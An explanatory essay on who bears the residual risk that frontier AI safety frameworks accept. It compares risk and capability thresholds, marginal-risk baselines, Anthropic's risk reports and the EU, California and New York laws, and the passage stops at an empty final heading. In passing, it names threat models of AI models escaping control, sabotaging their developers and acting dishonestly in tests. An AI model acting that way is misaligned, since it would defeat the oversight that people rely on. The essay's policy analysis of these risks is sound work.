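# Who Bears the Residual Risk That Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Accept

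## What does it mean to accept a risk, and why ask whose risk it is?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The abilities that make them useful to a chemist or a network engineer could also help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and some researchers worry that future models could escape human control. Since 2023 developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and reducing severe risks from their models and deciding when the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. In 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a policy (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A minority cover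 other harms, such as unlawful discrimination at scale.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" whenever they start a large training run or release a model. In their illustrative example, a company that releases a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will obtain a biological weapon with the system's help. The company accepts this increase, but most of the people who would die in such an attack are outside the company.

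### From inherent risk to acceptance

Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the process of getting from one to the other as a loop. The developer identifies ways a model could cause harm, estimates their likelihood and severity, and compares the result with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It repeats this until the risk meets the criteria, or else halts the release or withdraws the model.

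Suppose a model can give useful instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The inherent risk is the risk of releasing it without safeguards. The developer might train it to refuse such requests, filter its answers and watch for suspicious accounts. A few determined users may still get past these safeguards. The residual risk is the harm they could do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. Risk acceptance is the decision that this residual risk is low enough, or sufficiently justified, to proceed.

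*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the practice to AI, explains that in safety-critical industries a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The term is a little misleading, because a risk owner answers for the risk but may not be exposed to it. Safeguards can also bring risks of their own. The same paper gives the example of training on human ratings, which makes a model less likely to produce harmful content but can also make it more inclined to flatter its users. A developer that accepts this side effect reduces the danger to possible victims of misuse but adds a smaller one for ordinary users, who may be different people.

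A company can also accept risk without saying how much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that frameworks state the maximum risk a developer will accept, because otherwise the choice of safeguards sets that limit implicitly and outsiders have little to check. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and often leave the total implicit. A company could therefore accept a small residual risk from biology, another from cyberattacks and another from manipulation without deciding whether the combination is acceptable.

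### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers need some rule for when to add safeguards or stop. The commitments that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul allowed them to base such rules on model capabilities or on estimates of risk, and Koessler and colleagues explained the difference. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. In their template, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or limits on use, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon.

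Capability thresholds are by far the more common of the two, and nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey contained them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, defends them as a compromise in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. A developer can test a model's capabilities more easily than it can estimate deaths, and capabilities are more closely related to harm than the computing power used to train the model. But capability is only a proxy, because the chance of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model and how well society has prepared. Testing the model alone can't measure those things, and preparedness in particular varies a great deal from place to place.

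Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company would first set a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to a harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would cross the limit. Finally, it would pick safeguards that should bring the risk back under the limit. This makes the company decide how much risk it will tolerate before it sees the results, when it has less reason to talk itself into a convenient answer. But a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to estimate low, and estimates of AI risk are unreliable enough to make that easy. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, because much of the harm would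 fall on people outside the company.

Neither a capability threshold, which describes a model, nor a risk threshold, which describes harm, automatically identifies those outsiders. But a risk threshold's author could write it for particular people. Regulators of other dangerous industries often do something close to this by setting two limits. One covers individual risk, the probability, usually per year, that a hazard kills or seriously harms a particular person. The other covers societal risk, the probability that a single event harms at least a given number of people.

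Choices about scope matter too. Many developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each company measures itself against its competitors' latest models, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps rising. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also discuss a rule that would count only direct harms, which would include the victims of a malicious user but exclude workers displaced by AI. Such a rule may be sensible for practical reasons, but it leaves some people's losses out of the calculation before anyone compares the result with a limit.

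### Those exposed, those who benefit and those who decide

The method in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins by identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. One person can hold all three roles, as a motorcyclist out for a pleasure ride nearly does. Someone who lives under a flight path and never flies is only exposed to the risk, while passengers and airlines benefit and a regulator decides.

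With frontier AI, the developer decides whether to accept the risk, at least where no regulator steps in, and also earns money from the release. Users benefit and some might be harmed, but so might people who have never used the model, for example by catching a disease that someone engineered with its help. Hansson's second step is to look for ethically troubling combinations of roles. An obvious candidate is a decision-maker who benefits but bears little of the risk. The third step compares each person's risk with their own benefit and examines how both are distributed.

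Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper on autonomous robots. They point out that the main American risk management guidance and the EU's AI Act both deal with residual risk but leave open what makes it acceptable. In their view, that depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress, as well as on how large the risk is. A system might endanger only a few people and still be unfair if they are all workers or vulnerable users. Public acquiescence is also weak evidence that a risk is acceptable, since people may put up with a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative.

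A general-purpose model ends up in many products and countries, and Ziosi and colleagues note that it can be unclear which effects will fall on users and which on others. A developer cannot name everyone at risk, but it can often describe an exposed group, meaning people who share a raised chance of harm or a reduced ability to withstand it.

### Three releases with the same expected deaths

A small example shows what a threshold leaves out when it is defined only by a total. The numbers are hypothetical and are not estimates of the risk from any AI system.

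Imagine three possible releases of a model in a population of 100 million.

- In release A, everyone faces a 1 in 10 million risk of death each year, and the risks are independent, so one person's death makes nobody else's more likely.
- In release B, one million people each face an independent risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the other 99 million face none.
- In release C, there is a 1 in 10 million chance each year that all 100 million people die together.

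In professional risk analysis "risk" often means the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, as Hansson explained earlier in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). That calculation gives the expected number of deaths:

- A: 100,000,000 people × 1/10,000,000 = 10 deaths a year
- B: 1,000,000 people × 1/100,000 = 10 deaths a year
- C: 1/10,000,000 chance × 100,000,000 deaths = 10 deaths a year

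| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average risk across the population | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Highest individual risk | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | about 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 22,000 | 9,999,999 in 10 million |
| Deaths in a single event | 1 | 1 | 100 million |

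A limit on expected deaths would either allow all three releases or rule out all three. So would a limit on average risk per person, because the 99 million people at no risk in release B bring its average down to the same figure as the others. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued more generally in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that neither the expected number of deaths nor the average risk per person promotes an equitable balance of individual risks.

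Each exposed person in release B faces 100 times the risk that anyone faces in A or C, so a limit of 1 in a million per person per year would allow A and C but rule out B. The three roles can make B look worse still. Suppose the million exposed people rarely use AI and live in towns whose water plants run on outdated control software, while most of the benefits go to the other 99 million. The expected deaths are still 10. This comparison depends on knowing something about who the million are. Otherwise, each of the 100 million could only estimate their own risk as 1 in 10 million, and B would look just like A to all of them.

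Each person has the same chance of dying in releases A and C, so a limit on individual risk cannot distinguish them. They differ in how the deaths are grouped. Release A kills around 10 people in a typical year and more than 20 in roughly one year out of 600. Release C almost always kills nobody, but over a century it has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. A limit on societal risk would distinguish them, since the yearly chance of a single event that kills at least 1,000 people is zero in A and B and 1 in 10 million in C. A regulator who wanted to rule out both B and C would need limits on both individual and societal risk.

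In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) prove that when two people's individual risks of death are fixed, a stronger correlation between those risks always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. In one of their examples, the first person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and the second a 1 in 4 chance. The probability that both die is 1/8 if the risks are independent, 1/4 if the second person dies only when the first does, and zero if the second dies only when the first survives. The expected number of deaths is three quarters in all three cases.

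People disagree about whether C is worse than A. One argument that it is worse is that deaths can do extra damage when they happen together. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a remote village with two doctors, where losing one would be a tragedy and losing both would be a catastrophe for everyone left. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), Adrian Kent made the related argument that N deaths harm society at least N times as much as one, so an expected toll just below one death is not enough to make a risk of global catastrophe negligible. But someone who thinks each death matters equally however many others occur has no reason to prefer A, and Bernard and colleagues say it is not obvious that society should be averse to catastrophe. Ordinary opinion may lean towards such aversion. A follow-up to Keeney's article, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical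 Results* (1982), asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life with independent risks to everyone that added up to one expected death. Most gave answers that fitted an aversion to catastrophe better than a preference for equity, at least for the choices on offer.

Inequality is not an objection to C either. Philosophers distinguish judging a risk ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, from judging it ex post, by the harms that result. Release C is equal by both standards, because everyone has the same prospects and shares the same fate. That makes it more equal than A, where about ten people die and the rest live.

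The two concerns can conflict. Keeney showed that when risks are independent, spreading them more equally always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. Stefánsson illustrates this with two people, Ann and Bob. If Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, there is exactly one death. If each instead faces an independent 1 in 2 risk, the expected number of deaths is still one and their prospects are equal, but there is a 1 in 4 chance that both die. The effect hardly matters for small independent risks. Spreading the risk over the whole population, which turns B into A, raises the variance of the yearly death count by only about one part in 100,000.

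It matters much more when nobody knows how the risks are connected. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a planner who knows each person's risk but not how the risks depend on one another, and proves that in Keeney's setting a more equal allocation always brings more uncertainty about the total. A planner who knew only that each of 100 million people faced a 1 in 10 million risk could not tell release A from release C. With only the individual risks in release B, the worst case would be a 1 in 100,000 chance of one million deaths at once, which is a hundredth of the deaths in the worst case under equal exposure. AI developers probably know less than this planner, since, as Stefánsson notes, precise probabilities for the gravest AI risks do not exist.

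## What level of risk do AI companies accept, and do they say for whom?

AI companies could supply some of the missing information by stating which harms they count, what likelihood of those harms they accept, what they compare the risk with, and who is exposed to it. The largest developers have written a good deal about which harms they count, less about the likelihood they accept and what they compare the risk with, and very little about who is exposed.

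### Which harms count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets a lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. A cyberattack on a chain of hospitals that killed 300 patients would probably be too small for the first definition, but it would count under the second.

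The lower bar matters for small communities because a disaster in a single town can now be large enough to count. But the money test counts damage in rich places more readily than in poor ones. If floods destroyed the same number of families' homes in two cities, the property damage might be $1 billion in the rich city and $100 million in the poor one. The flood in the poor city would count only if it killed enough people. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI then judges the residual risk by the scale and probability of the possible harm, so two risks that match on both get the same rating, even if one falls on a whole country and the other on one district.

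Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains no such totals. The company uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on December 2. It has four thresholds:

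- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- AI systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI research itself.

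Only the second threshold specifies how large the disaster must be. Anthropic defines it in terms of weapons whose consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had instead referred to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The revision in May therefore included smaller disasters, but it also narrowed the threshold to models that can replace scarce experts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

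All four thresholds describe an attacker, a weapon or an AI system. The policy doesn't identify any group of people who would be more exposed than others if the safeguards failed.

### How much risk may remain

For the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that attackers "will not become significantly more likely to cause" catastrophic harm. The company puts no number on "significantly", so one reader might take it to mean a 1% increase and another a 50% increase. Either increase could be small or large in absolute terms, depending on how likely the attack was before.

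This standard is also a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for weapons that already exist, and to meet the matching standard for sabotage, but does not guarantee either. For AI that can automate research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

Anthropic previously made a stronger commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". It dropped this approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that the total risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledges that this situation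 has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's commitments now depend partly on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. If some competitors have weak safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead, the policy doesn't require a delay, although the company says it would strongly consider one. The protection that outsiders get from Anthropic's policy therefore depends on how other companies behave.

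Anthropic can also be more cautious than its policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause gives the most protection to people who might be harmed by outside users of a new model. It protects less against sabotage by models that developers use internally, where Anthropic expects that threat to appear first.

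Other companies set different thresholds. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set "critical capability levels". It called for an analysis showing that safeguards had reduced the risk to a manageable level before a model that reached one of these levels went on general release. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from 2025, reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. A model that only gave attackers another way to do what they could already do would not qualify.

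xAI did choose numbers. Its 2025 *Risk Management Framework* required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are limits on how a model behaves in tests, and they don't translate directly into a risk to anyone. A model that answered 1 in 20 would let through one answer if it received 20 dangerous queries, and 50,000 if it received a million. The harm would then depend on who sent the queries and what they did with the answers.

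### How marginal risk works

Meta's word "uniquely" implies a comparison with what attackers could do anyway, which is the idea behind marginal risk. To estimate marginal risk, a developer first picks a harm, such as a fatal cyberattack on a water plant. It then estimates the chance of that harm without the new release, given the other tools and models attackers could use, and the chance with the new model available and its safeguards in place. The marginal risk is the difference between the two.

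The level of risk a company accepts depends heavily on the baseline it uses. In a footnote to its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic suggests measuring a model's help against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline. A fixed baseline like these means the comparison includes everything AI has added since that year. If the baseline is instead the best models already on the market, it changes with every release.

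The million people in release B each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year because their water plants run on outdated control software, which makes 10 expected deaths a year. Suppose every company may release a model if it raises this risk by no more than 10% over the models already available. Ten releases then follow, one after another, and each uses the full allowance.

| Release | Expected deaths a year before | Added by this release | Expected deaths a year after | Total increase since the start |
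|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 10% |
| 2nd | 11.0 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 21% |
| 5th | 14.6 | 1.5 | 16.1 | 61% |
| 10th | 23.6 | 2.4 | 25.9 | 159% |

Every release passes, but each exposed person's risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 39,000. Because the allowance grows with each release, the tenth company may add more than twice as many expected deaths as the first. Averaged over the whole population of 100 million, the risk rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 4 million, which looks far less alarming.

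Measuring the increase in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, would slow the growth in risk but not stop it. If each release could add at most one expected death a year, the total could still double to 20 after ten releases. A fixed ceiling of 11 would block the second release unless someone first reduced the danger in another way, for example by replacing the control software.

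It also matters that the same people bear every increase. If each of the ten releases endangered a different million people, the total would rise just as much, but nobody's risk would rise by more than 2.4 in a million. In the example, the vulnerable water plants stay where they are, so the increases add up for the people who depend on them. A company that checks only its own marginal risk would have no reason to notice this accumulation.

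Some risk can also go uncounted when several models could help with the same attack. If five companies release equally capable models, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on each, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time with one model available and about 41% of the time with all five. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would lower the attacker's chances by only 6.6 percentage points. Those five contributions add up to about 33 points, so no company's figure includes the remaining 8 or so.

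The gap between each company's marginal risk and the risk to the people exposed grows if the safeguards fail together. Suppose one trick gets past all five models, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding it. Withdrawing any one model would not lower that chance, because the trick would still work on the other four. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, while the people exposed face a 10% chance that the attacker succeeds.

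Marginal risk is still a useful concept. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects nobody and deprives its users of the benefits. But this argument supports a decision by one company that cannot influence the others. It is much weaker when five companies rely on it, or when a regulator who could restrain them all at once does.

Anthropic partly addresses this in the February report by considering both the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. In the example with the single trick, the second measure would include the 10% risk that the first leaves out.

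Anthropic has also set conditions on using marginal risk to justify a decision. If it judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and partly relies on its own small contribution to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from people other than the company's executives. These conditions make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they don't limit the total risk or require a check on whether the same people bear each increase.

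### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, it must assess the residual risk and then explain whether it believes that "corresponding benefits" justify the risks. This step, called the risk-benefit determination, is unusually explicit for a company document because it requires Anthropic to give a reason for accepting the risk as well as an estimate of it.

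In a short first determination in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage and from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from new kinds of these weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

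Anthropic counted what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry by staying among the leading developers, and gave examples. It did not try to add up everything that people gain from using its models.

| What Anthropic counts | Whom it reaches first |
|---|---|
| Discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, and extra support for users whose work has a social benefit | Nonprofits and selected customers |
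| Tools for genomics and for searching scientific literature | Scientists, more than 10,000 of whom used the tools in 28 days |
| Methods for training safer models, blocking misuse and preventing theft | Other AI developers, and the public if those developers adopt them |
| Advice on AI laws and export controls | Policymakers |
| Published research on jobs, elections and the behavior of its own models | Researchers, officials and interested members of the public |

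Some of these benefits could go to the same people who bear the risk. If another company copies a safeguard against misuse for biological weapons, everyone such a weapon might harm is a little safer, including people who never use AI. This is probably the strongest argument for the test as Anthropic applied it. But the benefit is indirect, and much of it depends on what other developers and governments do. Discounts and research tools are more certain benefits, but they mostly go to people who already have some connection with the technology.

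Anthropic does not estimate the benefits and risks in common units, so readers can't check how much they differ. It also doesn't say whether any group might lose overall. It acknowledges that building powerful models may speed up other developers, who could copy its methods, train on its models' answers or attract more investment without necessarily adopting similar safeguards. It could not measure these effects, but it calls them a meaningful caveat to its finding that the risks were low.

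The choice of threats also affects whose risk is counted. Anthropic prioritizes threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and sometimes roughly estimates the expected damage. It also looks for a clear role for AI, checks the scenario against history, and considers whether there would be early warning signs. These are sensible ways to find the threats with the largest total damage, but they would rank two threats with the same total equally even if one fell on the whole world and the other on a small population that already faced several similar dangers.

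The harms left off the list are often those whose victims are easiest to identify. Other teams at Anthropic work on child safety, suicide and self-harm, users' delusions and the effects of AI on jobs. Anthropic says it leaves these out of the risk reports because concentrating on a few catastrophic threats leads to better safeguards than spreading its attention over many. That may well be a good way to organize research, but it also means that Anthropic does not count children, people at risk of suicide or workers as exposed groups in the determination, while most of the remaining threats could harm anybody.

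The omission of cyberattacks is harder to explain, since they can be catastrophic and their likely targets are often known. Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave them out of the core threats, even if the reason is that a cyberattack alone is not catastrophic enough. Anthropic does assess cyber offense and harmful manipulation under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

### What changed in August

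In its second *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic again found that its models passed the societal cost-benefit test, with the benefits of current deployment outweighing the identified risks, according to a news item carried by Webull.

By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic now rated the risk from misaligned AI as low, the risk from automated research as low but with less confidence than before, and the biological risk as low but not negligible. In its February report, three of its four ratings had been "very low". That report predicted that Anthropic's argument might have to rely more on the section on benefits if the risks rose.

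The list of benefits grew, and much of the new material concerned Anthropic's conduct. It included the long delay before the release of Mythos Preview, limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, support for some state safety laws, and work on job market disruption. The basic reasoning was still that the world gains from having a company like Anthropic at the frontier. Mowshowitz sees some merit in these claims but points out that the company cannot be objective about whether its own existence is worth the risk.

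The August report also gave probabilities for the threat from new biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of trying to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful developer has a 5–20% chance per decade of using the weapon or letting it escape. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for each attacker, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. The report's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which ten such attackers would produce.

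Mowshowitz considers several of these figures too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. As given, they span a 400-fold range, with a high end of about 0.2% a year. They describe the general risk of such an event, not how much Anthropic's models add to it or how much risk the company would accept. The report also uses a total to illustrate the stakes: a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage.

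Anthropic is much more specific about people when it writes about benefits than about risks. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* describes health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who use the company's models in responding to an Ebola outbreak. It also describes a team in Burkina Faso that turned clinic registers into dashboards, found a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and noticed that only 1,762 of more than 6,000 women who came for prenatal care had given birth with a health worker present. People served by clinics like these would probably also be among the worst placed in a pandemic, so a risk report could mention them too.

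### Why the companies avoid numerical limits

Missing numbers are a weakness across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 assessment that recommended stating a maximum risk, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze, evaluate and reduce risks, and how they govern this process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52%.

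The assessors found that nearly all the companies failed to define a quantitative risk tolerance, which is a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. The companies also generally failed to specify capability thresholds for pausing development and to search systematically for unknown risks. The scores reflect what the companies had put in writing, not how dangerous their models were, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

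In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave that rewrite a mixed review. They welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that these still rely largely on self-reporting. They preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worried that competitors might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz no longer takes the written thresholds literally. He would expect the company to change a threshold or work around it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold even if it hadn't.

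The companies' main defense is that the science is not good enough. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be sufficient. It has found fixed lists of controls too rigid and prefers to require a strong argument for safety, though it admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as strong. Its experience gives this defense some support. An earlier version of its policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a capability threshold, but the company dropped that figure because it could not confidently predict the right size. It has also repeatedly revised its threshold for automated AI research.

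A company can get round a numerical limit by underestimating its risk, but describing the risk in words gives it at least as much leeway. Anthropic has described its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", yet the overall ratings in February were phrases such as "very low but not negligible". Two people could agree on that phrase while one meant a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million.

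Uncertainty may also partly explain why developers don't say who is exposed. Nobody can say where a pathogen that does not yet exist would first spread, or whom it would kill most often. It is even harder to identify the victims of sabotage inside an AI company, because the harm would come through a later catastrophe. For threats like these, a developer that listed exposed groups in detail would mostly be guessing.

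The excuse is weaker for attacks with familiar targets. Governments and utilities often know which hospitals and water plants run on old software, and doctors know a good deal about who is most vulnerable to existing diseases. Anthropic published a 400-fold range for the chance of a biological catastrophe, so it could also publish an equally rough description of who would be worst placed in each scenario, with the same warning.

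## What do laws require, and who pays if harm occurs?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's frontier AI law requires a developer to describe who would be worst off if its safeguards failed. Both largely let the developer decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The law also affects who bears the risk by determining who pays after a disaster. If the losses are large enough, most fall on the victims, their insurers and taxpayers.

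### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models extra duties to assess and mitigate "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through the products and services that other businesses build on the models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

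The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and covers fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could qualify even if nobody died. But it also requires scale, so a severe harm confined to one small community might not count. Because the definition refers to the EU market, it is also unclear whether it covers a disaster that happens entirely outside the EU, for example in West Africa.

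The Act doesn't explain when a systemic risk is low enough to accept. A voluntary code fills the gap, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out a procedure:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks from its model. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
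2. For each of these four, it defines measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached.
3. It compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, users can get past safeguards and later changes can make a model more capable.
4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It justifies the decision in a written report to the EU's AI Office and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
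5. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or restricts or withdraws it.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous once it can guide a novice through eight of the ten steps needed to grow a pathogen. If tests might miss two of the steps a model can help with, the developer could treat a model that manages six in testing as if it had managed eight. This margin protects everyone the pathogen could infect, wherever they live.

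CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers still choose how much risk to accept, though they must do so in advance. The code also requires them to judge the overall risk, a judgment that many company frameworks leave implicit. But a developer can complete every step without asking whether the same people are exposed to several risks.

### Minors and vulnerable groups

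The AI Act requires providers of what it calls high-risk systems to give more consideration to the people affected. These systems include software for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and grading exams, and AI used as a safety component in some products. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce the risk until it judges both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

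Article 27 adds a duty for public bodies and some private users of these systems, such as banks that score borrowers. Before using a system, they must list the kinds of people and groups it is likely to affect and the specific harms those people could suffer. This resembles the first step of Hansson's ethical risk analysis, which identifies who is exposed.

These rules don't apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. They don't define "acceptable", and a provider could consider the effects on children and still go ahead.

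The two sets of rules differ for a practical reason. A company that sells exam-grading software knows that students will be exposed to its mistakes, while the developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use. But this reason is weaker for the four risks that the code singles out, since each already comes with a fairly specific scenario. If a bank uses a frontier model to score borrowers, someone will eventually have to identify which borrowers could lose out, but no one has to identify which towns would suffer most if the same model helped an attacker shut down water plants.

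### Catastrophe in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does use numbers. As reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

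- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information, risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and harms to which the model did not materially contribute, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. An earlier draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

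Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the act closely tracks California's law. Both laws use the same thresholds for numbers of people and dollar amounts. One difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

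The figure of 50 people determines only which risks a developer must address in its published framework, and does not limit how much risk it may accept. The developer sets its own thresholds, publishes them and follows them. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that SB 53, as it then stood, did not set particular standards for safety plans. A developer that accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe could probably comply as easily as one that accepted 1 in a million.

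### What a count of deaths or dollars leaves out

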